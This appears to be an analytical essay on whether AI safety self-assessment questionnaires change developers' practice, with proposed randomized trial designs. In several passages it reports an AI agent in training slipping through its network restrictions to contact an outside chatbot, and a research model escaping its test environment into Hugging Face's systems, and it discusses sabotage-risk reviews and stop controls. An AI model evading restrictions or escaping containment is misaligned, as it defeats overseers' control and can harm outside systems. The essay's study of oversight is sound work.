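Setting a deadline alone may not change practice much. *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial at a large company that offered its employees free flu shots and sent them all a letter with the times and places. Among employees whose letter had only this information, 33.1% got the shot. Adding a space to write down a date raised this by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while adding a space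 for both a date and a time raised it by 4.2 points.

There is no comparable trial of naming an owner, because the person responsible for getting a flu shot is obviously the employee who wants it. The case for naming an owner rests on an analogy with audit and feedback, which works better when it measures an individual's work rather than a team's.

The owner also needs the power to act, so who answers the form could matter as much as what it says. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 30 managers pushed for a test, but only 6 companies ran it because other people had to agree first. If the research heads answered the question themselves and it persuaded 30 of them, the step of getting their agreement would disappear, and 30 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 12 companies would run the test.

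### Promising in public

Setting a goal has an average effect size of 0.34 on behavior, according to *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017), a meta-analysis of 141 papers. Goals worked best when they were difficult, set publicly or shared by a group. An AI company's public safety commitment can have all three features.

The companies' record is less encouraging. Besides weakening their promises to pause, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted. A person who publicly promises to exercise mostly either keeps the promise or breaks it, with only embarrassment to fear, but a company can also rewrite its promise.

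Publishing a commitment is better than keeping it private, because outsiders can see when it changes. A company has less time and less reason to rewrite a narrow commitment with an end date, such as finishing one test before one release, than a promise about what it would do in an emergency. A narrow commitment also makes moral licensing less likely, because the company gets little credit until it has done the work.

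### Signatures and honesty oaths

Forms often end with a signature under a statement that the answers are true. Moving the signature to the top was once a popular example of a cheap, clever improvement. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people who signed before filling in a form lied less than people who signed afterward. Their evidence included an experiment with customers of a car insurance company, who had a financial reason to understate how far they drove. Some government agencies adopted the idea.

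Moving the signature from the end of a form to the beginning doesn't make people more honest. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which the original researchers co-wrote, found no effect in five new experiments with 4,559 people or in a preregistered repeat of one of the original experiments with 1,235. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that the data in the original car insurance experiment were fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

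Asking people to take an explicit oath has better support. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who could earn more by cheating on taxes in an online game. Ten oaths significantly increased honest payment, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work best, so whoever writes one for a safety form should test several.

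An oath could make answers more honest, which would be useful, but it would change what developers disclose rather than what they do. It also wouldn't prevent honest mistakes, since the freelancers who thought Base64 protected their passwords could have sworn to their answers sincerely.

### Showing how peers answered

Doctors respond to comparisons with their peers. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) covers 1,581 medical practices in England that prescribed unusually many antibiotics. Half got a letter from the country's chief medical officer saying they prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of the practices in their area. Over the next six months, they prescribed 3.3% less than the other half. The change is small, but a letter costs almost nothing, and the practices, like AI developers, are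 organizations rather than individuals.

The letter quoted real prescription counts, but a safety questionnaire would produce only the peers' answers, and a company that sees a rival's well-phrased answer can copy the phrasing. Showing companies what is normal is also risky when the norm is bad. If a company learns that most of its competitors don't let outsiders test a model before staff use it, it also learns that it can skip this testing. It makes more sense to show companies the best verified practice than the average answer.

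### Following up

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 138 studies, found that getting people to monitor their progress toward a goal had an average effect size of 0.40 on whether they reached it. The effect was larger when they wrote their progress down or reported it publicly. As in the research on plans, most participants already wanted to reach the goal.

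The best evidence about developers is the password experiment, in which most freelancers submitted new code after a message named a specific fault. A general email asking about progress on safety would probably prompt fewer changes, so a follow-up should quote the team's own plan and ask for the result. It should arrive before the release rather than with next year's questionnaire.

### Having someone check the answers

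Some AI companies now let outsiders examine their self-assessments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and other materials. METR (2026) thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

In a much more critical review, METR (2026) did not think the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey about how people used Anthropic's models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A developer filling in an ordinary questionnaire could probably have cited the same survey without being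 challenged.

These reviewers worked from documents that the company had written. In October 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave a METR team roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.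 METR can publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It sets rules for how they agree on the scope of their work, talk to employees, settle disputes with the company and disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

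An embedded evaluator, unlike a form, can ask an engineer at the next desk whether the official answer is true. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Both arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether they have changed how either company works. The strongest evidence for them still comes from audit and feedback in other fields.

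Most developers will never have six researchers on site to check their answers. An outsider could instead check a random sample, such as one answer in ten, which takes less work. Because the developer doesn't know in advance which answers will be checked, it needs evidence for all of them.

### Making the release wait

A gate is a rule that work can't continue until someone meets a condition. Canada's form has one, since the score can determine whether a human must make the final decision. OpenAI now uses several. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use inside the company and use by the public. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表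 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

OpenAI also introduced a mandatory evaluation of its model Astra before wider internal use, though not necessarily by outside testers. The company reported in its survey answers that outside testing has finished only after such use began.

OpenAI wants its reviews to develop into *safety cases*, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". Aviation and nuclear power already use something similar. A safety case requires a team to argue that its answers together show the system is safe, and a reviewer can challenge that argument, whereas a team can complete a questionnaire item by item without ever considering the system as a whole. OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning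 run on a frontier model, but it describes full safety cases as a goal it is still working toward.

There is no estimate of how much gates like these change behavior. They should have a strong effect, because a team that can't release its model without a test has a strong reason to run one, but the team has just as much reason to describe a poor test as a good one. A gate that depends on unchecked answers may be worse than no gate, because it rewards the least candid teams.

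It also matters who decides whether a model can be released. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who can overrule the advisers are also responsible for releasing products.

OpenAI has stopped work and tightened its requirements in response to incidents rather than self-assessments. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, because of an incident that its monitoring system had caught. It tightened its requirements after a research model broke out of its test environment in July and got into Hugging Face's systems.

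### One question, rewritten

The September incident also shows what is wrong with many safety questions. An AI agent in training had found a gap in its network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. Suppose a questionnaire had asked the following:

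> Does your organization have a procedure for stopping an AI agent that misbehaves?

A company in that position could truthfully have answered yes. A better item can be built up in stages.

1. **Name a specific act.** "Before the next release, will you test whether staff can stop every running copy of the agent?" The team now has to think about something it might or might not do.
2. **Ask for an if-then plan.** "Complete this sentence: when a version enters final safety testing, we will..." One team might write that it will start 200 copies in a closed environment, set off an alarm without warning the staff on duty, and time how long it takes for the last copy to stop.
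3. **Ask for an owner and a date.** "Who will run this test, and on what day? Can that person delay the release?"
4. **Ask for proof.** "Attach the log. It should show when the alarm went off, when someone gave the order to stop, and when the last copy stopped. Who outside the team will check it?"
5. **Attach a consequence.** "What is the longest acceptable time from alarm to stop? Who has to approve a release that exceeds it, and where will you publish the reason?"

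The three times in the log matter because any one of them can be too long even when the others are short. OpenAI has since built a central control system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a big improvement, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people spend working out what has happened and whether to act.

A completed item might read:

> When version 4 enters final safety testing, Maria Chen, the release manager, will start 200 copies of the agent in a closed environment and set off an unannounced alarm. She will do this by March 12 and has the authority to delay the release. The security team will check the log. If any copy is still running 10 minutes after the alarm, the release will be delayed until a repeat test succeeds or the chief executive publishes a reason for going ahead.

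Maria Chen's answer will prove right or wrong on March 13, but real questionnaires get very different answers. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote, "Evaluation methods include internal testing, red teaming, and external collaborations." This is presumably true, and nothing that happens next year could make it false.

The stages have very unequal support:

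| What the rewrite adds | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A specific act | Randomized trials on individuals, with an average effect near zero in the best ones |
| An if-then plan | Many randomized trials on individuals, and one small experiment in which developers wrote plans |
| A date | A randomized trial in which a date alone had no significant effect |
| An owner | Analogy with feedback on individuals' work |
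| Proof that an outsider checks | Randomized trials in medicine and scientific publishing, applied to AI companies by analogy |
| A release that waits | Analogy and current practice, with no trials |

The features that seem most powerful have mostly not been tested properly. Randomizing the wording of a letter is much easier than randomizing which companies have to delay a product.

### What the law adds

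California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to describe some of their safety practices. According to the website TensorFeed, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

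SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Voluntary questionnaires carry no such penalty. The Future of Life Institute can give a company a bad grade if it discovers a false answer, but it can't fine the company.

However, developers write their own frameworks. A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 is therefore much more effective at punishing developers for not following their policies than at preventing them from weakening those policies to match their practice.

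Developers that follow the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must keep technical documents that officials can review, according to CIO Dive. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, they must also consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on their most capable models, and revise a report if further training changes what a model can do. It is sensible to tie updates to changes in the model, because the effect of answering a self-assessment may fade within months.

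So far, the clearest response is more disclosure. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its existing practices line up with both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and, for the risk that a model might get around human oversight, some that it uses only internally. Rules that begin at release would start too late for models like the one mainly responsible for the July break-in, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

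### Measuring and persuading at the same time

Survey researchers have good reason to object to the rewritten item, because it makes one answer look much better than the others. They try to word questions neutrally so that the answers describe what people really do. Pushing companies toward good answers makes those answers a less reliable guide to what the companies do.

Suppose 40 of 100 companies test whether they can stop their agents. A regulator introduces a persuasive new form, which leads 3 more companies to run the test and another 10 to claim falsely that they do. The regulator counts 53 companies and concludes that the form led 13 more to run the test, when it led only 3 to do so. The regulator may also not follow up with the 10 companies that made false claims, although they need attention more than before.

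It helps to separate questions that measure past practice from those meant to change it. The form can begin with a plain question about the past, such as "In how many of your last five releases did you run this test before release?", worded the same way every year, and then ask for plans on a separate page. Regulators and index-makers should count only the answers about the past and use the plans to decide what to check next time. A company that knows the planning page is coming may still shade its earlier answers. Checking the logs is the only real protection against this, and once somebody does, the persuasive wording does little to distort the measurement.

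A regulator that can't check companies' answers has to choose between measuring their practice and trying to change it. If it needs to know how many companies have a safeguard, it should ask neutrally and accept that asking will probably change very little.

### Gaming and paperwork

Public scores make the problem worse because companies go for the easiest points, as they did in the transparency index. For example, if a company gets a point for having a plan, it will write one.

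Supporters of scoring can fairly reply that companies ignore private forms even more easily. Both sides are probably right, so scorers should choose carefully what earns points. Companies shouldn't earn points for intentions or for answering the form, although the Future of Life Institute counts answering. They should lose fewer points for admitting that a test failed than for hiding it, or nobody will admit it. Changing the exact test from year to year stops companies from preparing for only one version, but it also makes their scores harder to compare over time.

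The complaint about paperwork is also partly right. Canada's form has 106 questions. If five people each spend 10 minutes on every question, the form takes about 88 hours in total, or more than two weeks of one person's time. Maria Chen could run her test several times in two weeks. The extra questions don't seem to change behavior more, and a tired team will start copying old answers.

Most questions don't need to be rewritten this way. A regulator could start with a few yes-or-no questions, as Australia does, and accept existing legal documents for general descriptions of a company's policies. A language model can draft those descriptions without much loss. The team should then spend its time on three or four items like the rewritten one, chosen because the safeguard matters, the company may not have it, and there is still time to build it before the release.

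## How could the effect on AI developers be measured?

The most practical way to measure the effect is to run experiments within companies. Researchers would randomly choose which teams complete a self-assessment, or which safeguards a company must answer questions about. They would then check logs and software to see what developers did, rather than asking them. Comparing whole companies won't work because there are too few large AI developers.

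Nobody appears to have published or announced a trial like this. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that only two were controlled experiments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials of how using AI affects people, not of how governance affects developers. The nearest example, from another industry, is *Delegation, Monitoring, and Incentives*, a registered trial of different ways to allocate authority between a large Chinese firm and its 149 suppliers, with an end date of March 2026. It suggests that companies can be randomized, at least when a big customer takes part.

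### Too few companies

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% *power* at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the effect size quadruples the number of companies needed.

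| Effect (d) | Source of the estimate | Companies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Wood and colleagues, all tests | About 270 |
| 0.17 | Wood and colleagues, field studies | About 540 |
| 0.06 | Miles and colleagues | About 4,400 |

The 2025 transparency index covered 13 companies. If six of them answered a questionnaire and seven didn't, the trial could reliably detect only an effect size of about 1.6 or larger, enough to raise the share of companies running a test from 40% to about 92%. Explicitly telling students to store passwords securely had an effect close to that size, and a questionnaire is unlikely to have one as large.

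Including smaller companies doesn't fully solve the problem. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice*, a voluntary project on AI governance has data on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Even if all of them joined a trial, it could only detect effects of about 0.10 or larger, and few of these companies build advanced models. The new guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter 0.5% significance level for novel findings, which would raise the required sample size from 4,400 to about 7,400.

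Large AI companies also influence each other. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Wan and colleagues found that all five scored in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. If one of them improved a safeguard because of a questionnaire, the others might copy it. The comparison group would then improve too, making the questionnaire look less effective than it was.

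### Randomizing teams

A company with many product teams could choose half of them at random to answer the self-assessment. All the teams would face the same laws, competitors and chief executive, so none of these could explain a difference between the two halves.

The main risk is *contamination*, in which teams in the comparison group get some of the treatment. An engineer might mention the questions at lunch, or a team might add an automatic test to software that everyone uses. The company could reduce this risk by randomizing whole departments, but it would then have fewer units to compare. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends randomizing at the lowest practical level, partly because contamination predictably makes the effect look smaller.

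Releases from the same team also tend to be alike, so ten releases from one team tell researchers less than one release from each of ten teams. The *intracluster correlation* (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 for no more alike than any other releases to 1 for identical. The number of releases needed rises by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of releases per team. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical ICCs of 0.01 to 0.10 for training programs. A team's release habits are probably more consistent than that, so suppose the ICC is 0.3. Suppose also that a company has 60 teams, each team makes ten releases during the trial, and researchers record whether the team ran a particular safety test before each release.

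1. Thirty teams answer the self-assessment and 30 don't, which gives 300 releases in each group.
2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.
3. The 300 releases are therefore worth only 300 / 3.7 = 81 independent ones.
4. The smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is √(15.7 / 81) = 0.44.

If 40% of releases would get the test anyway, the self-assessment would have to raise that to about 60% for the trial to reliably detect the effect. Running the trial for twice as long, with 20 releases per team, would lower the smallest detectable effect only to 0.42, while doubling the number of teams would lower it to 0.31.

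Records from before the trial can help almost as much as extra teams. If a team's earlier testing rate correlates at 0.7 with its rate during the trial, adjusting for the earlier rate removes about half the random variation (0.7² = 0.49). This also lowers the detectable effect to 0.31, without the company having to ask anyone for more information.

Detecting an effect of 0.06 would still be far from feasible, since it would take about 1,600 teams in each group, or 800 with good records. But audit and feedback has an average effect of about 0.21, which a trial could detect with about 70 teams in each group and good records. A trial of self-assessments with outside checks is therefore realistic for a very large company or several companies together. A trial of the questions alone could only rule out a large effect.

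At small companies with few teams to compare, even a very large effect might not be statistically significant. Hemming and Taljaard give eight units, four in each group, as the minimum for a simple randomization test. Eight teams can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if self-assessments had no effect, the most extreme result in either direction would have a probability of 2/70, or about 3%. Six teams can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, which raises that probability to 10%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Hemming and Taljaard also recommend a small-sample correction for trials with fewer than about 40 units.

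### Randomizing topics

Another option is to ask every company some questions but choose at random which questions each company gets. *An adaptable implementation package targeting evidence-based indicators in primary care* (Willis, Collinson and colleagues, 2020) used a similar design with English medical practices. Forty practices received feedback and training on diabetes, and another 40 received the same kind of help with risky prescriptions. Both outcomes were measured in all 80, so each group served as the comparison for the other. A parallel trial did the same for blood pressure and for drugs that prevent strokes.

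The program reduced risky prescriptions (odds ratio 0.82) but had no clear effect on the other three outcomes. Every practice in the comparison received some help, so extra attention can't explain the difference. The researchers also left 34 practices alone to test whether merely being in a study mattered. Practices took part unless they opted out, so the results depend less on volunteers.

For frontier AI companies, a study could randomize which safeguards each company is asked about. Each of the 13 companies would be asked about its own random ten from a list of 20. That gives 260 combinations of company and safeguard, 130 that were asked about and 130 that weren't, and lowers the smallest detectable effect from about 1.6 standard deviations to about 0.35. Each company is compared with itself, so it doesn't matter that Anthropic is more careful than DeepSeek. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025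 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used a similar design, randomly choosing which of their own tasks developers could use AI for.

The 0.35 is optimistic because it was calculated as if the 260 company-safeguard combinations were independent. A simple way to allow for clustering within companies is to subtract each company's adoption rate for the safeguards it wasn't asked about from its rate for those it was, then test whether the average of the 13 differences is above zero. The trial will be less able to detect an effect if companies react very differently to being asked.

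Contamination within a company can distort the result in either direction. After answering a question about stopping an AI agent, the team might also check the agent's internet access, which would hide some of the effect. Or it might move staff from controlling internet access to working on how to stop the agent, which would exaggerate the effect. Putting closely related questions in the same bundle would limit both problems. The index-maker would also have to keep the forms private until the study ends, or companies could read each other's questions.

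### Staggering the dates

A regulator that wants every team to complete a self-assessment can still randomize when each one does it. With 60 teams, 15 could start in each of January, April, July and October. In May, researchers would compare the 30 teams that had answered with the 30 still waiting. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design.

Staggering the start dates may be easier for companies to accept because every team eventually completes the form. But teams that start in October may hear about the form in January and prepare for it. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), a study that told advertising companies about security flaws, describes a similar problem. The researchers told the comparison group about the flaws only at the end, because those companies might otherwise have asked business partners in the notified group to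 fix them.

More teams will have answered by autumn than by spring, so the effect of a new law in the summer could be mistaken for an effect of the form. The analysis therefore has to account for calendar time as well as similarity within teams. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* reports that design-effect formulas exist for staggered trials. Hemming and Taljaard warn that these designs may assume an effect that begins at once and stays constant. That assumption fits poorly here, because a new safeguard may take months to build and the influence of a question may fade.

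In some trials, two groups take turns getting the treatment. This is more efficient, but it won't work for questionnaires, because teams that answer the questions first will still remember them after the groups swap.

### Groups that nobody surveys first

Suppose a regulator surveys every team about its practices, then inspects some teams at random to test whether inspections improve safety. If the survey itself changes what teams do, the trial may misestimate the effect of inspections. A *Solomon four-group design* addresses this by also randomizing which teams are surveyed. One group gets both, one gets only the inspection, one gets only the survey, and one gets neither.

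Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of the survey alone. The design also shows whether the survey makes inspections more or less effective. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with Cherokee women that shows why this matters. The table gives the share of women who reported going for cervical screening.

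| | Interviewed beforehand | Not interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Health education at home | 71% | 76% |
| No health education | 65% | 63% |

Health education appears to add 6 percentage points among the women who were interviewed and 13 among those who weren't. An ordinary trial, which interviews everyone, would have found only the 6-point increase. In a Norwegian study, by contrast, sex education seemed to increase condom use only among students who had filled in a questionnaire first. Either pattern could be partly chance, and McCambridge and colleagues found the evidence from all ten studies they reviewed too weak to show whether interviews or questionnaires change a program's effect.

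The drawback is that this design needs more teams to show whether the survey changes how well inspections work. With the 60 teams from the earlier example, 15 in each group, the trial could still detect an average survey effect of 0.44, but it could reliably detect that change only if it was at least about 0.88. Contamination and similar releases remain problems, and the same design effect applies.

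If outsiders check the teams' answers, one of the four groups is impossible, because outsiders can't check answers a team hasn't given. *Personalised Normative Feedback for Preventing Alcohol Misuse in University Students* describes a trial that used three groups for this reason. For AI developers, one group could answer the form and have its answers checked, another could answer without a check, and the third could skip the form. This would be the most useful trial to run, because it would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the check.

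### Outcomes that don't depend on the developer's word

Surveying the comparison teams about whether they run safety tests would be a mistake, because it would give them the treatment they are supposed to go without. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, from the British project MERIT, warns about this kind of overlap. Its 14 recommendations are for health trials, but several apply directly: measuring every group in the same way, taking as few measurements as possible, and using existing records.

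The best record of AI developers' behavior is probably a log of the tests they run before each release. The log should be generated automatically, starting before the trial. Otherwise, a team that has completed the self-assessment may start recording tests it was already running, and researchers would mistake this for an improvement in its testing.

Researchers could also measure how long companies take to fix faults that outsiders report. For example, *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a security flaw that was reported to 28 providers of language models, starting in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some others declined to fix it or never replied. If half of the providers had been randomly chosen to complete a self-assessment beforehand, comparing the two groups' repair times would have been a fair but small test of its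 effect.

Averaging repair times over only the repaired flaws makes repairs look faster than they are. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which covers software that connects AI models to other tools, reports that repaired flaws took an average of 37.3 days to fix, but unrepaired ones had already been open for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended. It is better to compare the share of flaws fixed within a set period, such as 90 days.

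Deadlines can also hide an effect. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports security flaws to software companies, gives them 120 days to produce a fix. *SoK* (2026) found that the median time in the initiative's records stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. If companies work to the deadline, a questionnaire is unlikely to speed them up. By contrast, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Linux distributions took a median of one day to ship certain fixes, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

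Security researchers have run large trials with this kind of outcome. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020), researchers told randomly chosen website owners that their sites were misconfigured, and 56.6% of them fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of owners who weren't told. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), a trial with 1,359 German website operators, 48.9% of those notified had fixed the problem after a month, compared with 4.3% of the others. These effect sizes, about 1.4 and 1.7, are far larger than any average effect of asking questions, but the messages pointed out a specific fault. A similar trial for AI developers could compare such a message with a question about the same fault.

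Some safeguards leave no public trace, so somebody has to check them from inside the company. Embedded assessors, such as METR's team at Anthropic, could read a random sample of logs or hold a surprise drill. They shouldn't know which teams completed the self-assessment, or they may look harder for improvements in those teams.

The developers shouldn't know too much about the study either. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that people may change their behavior if they discover an experiment. The MERIT guidance allows researchers to withhold some information, but only if an ethics committee agrees and they withhold as little as possible. As a reasonable compromise, the company could tell all its staff that it will be trying out safety forms that year, but not which logs the researchers will read.

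### Telling practice from disclosure

To separate a practice change from a disclosure change, researchers have to measure both for every team and cross them. Suppose 100 teams answer questions about a safety test and 100 don't. The logs show who ran the test, and the public documentation shows who reported running it. The results might look like this:

| | Not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test and reported it | 20 | 33 |
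| Ran the test but didn't report it | 20 | 10 |
| Reported a test that the logs don't show | 2 | 9 |
| Did neither | 58 | 48 |

In this invented example, the number of teams that report running the test rises from 22 to 42, but the number that run it rises only from 40 to 43. Seven of the 20 extra reports are false, and most of the other 13 come from teams that would have run the test anyway.

Dates also help distinguish changes in practice from changes in disclosure. If a team ran a test in March, answered the questions in May and published the result in June, the questions may have caused the publication but not the test. Researchers should also preregister a change in practice, rather than in disclosure, as the main outcome.

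Reflection is the hardest of the three to measure, because asking a team whether it thought about a problem may prompt it to start thinking about it. Researchers should therefore collect the logs before conducting interviews. The MERIT guidance suggests asking only some participants such questions, and a random sample from each group would be enough.
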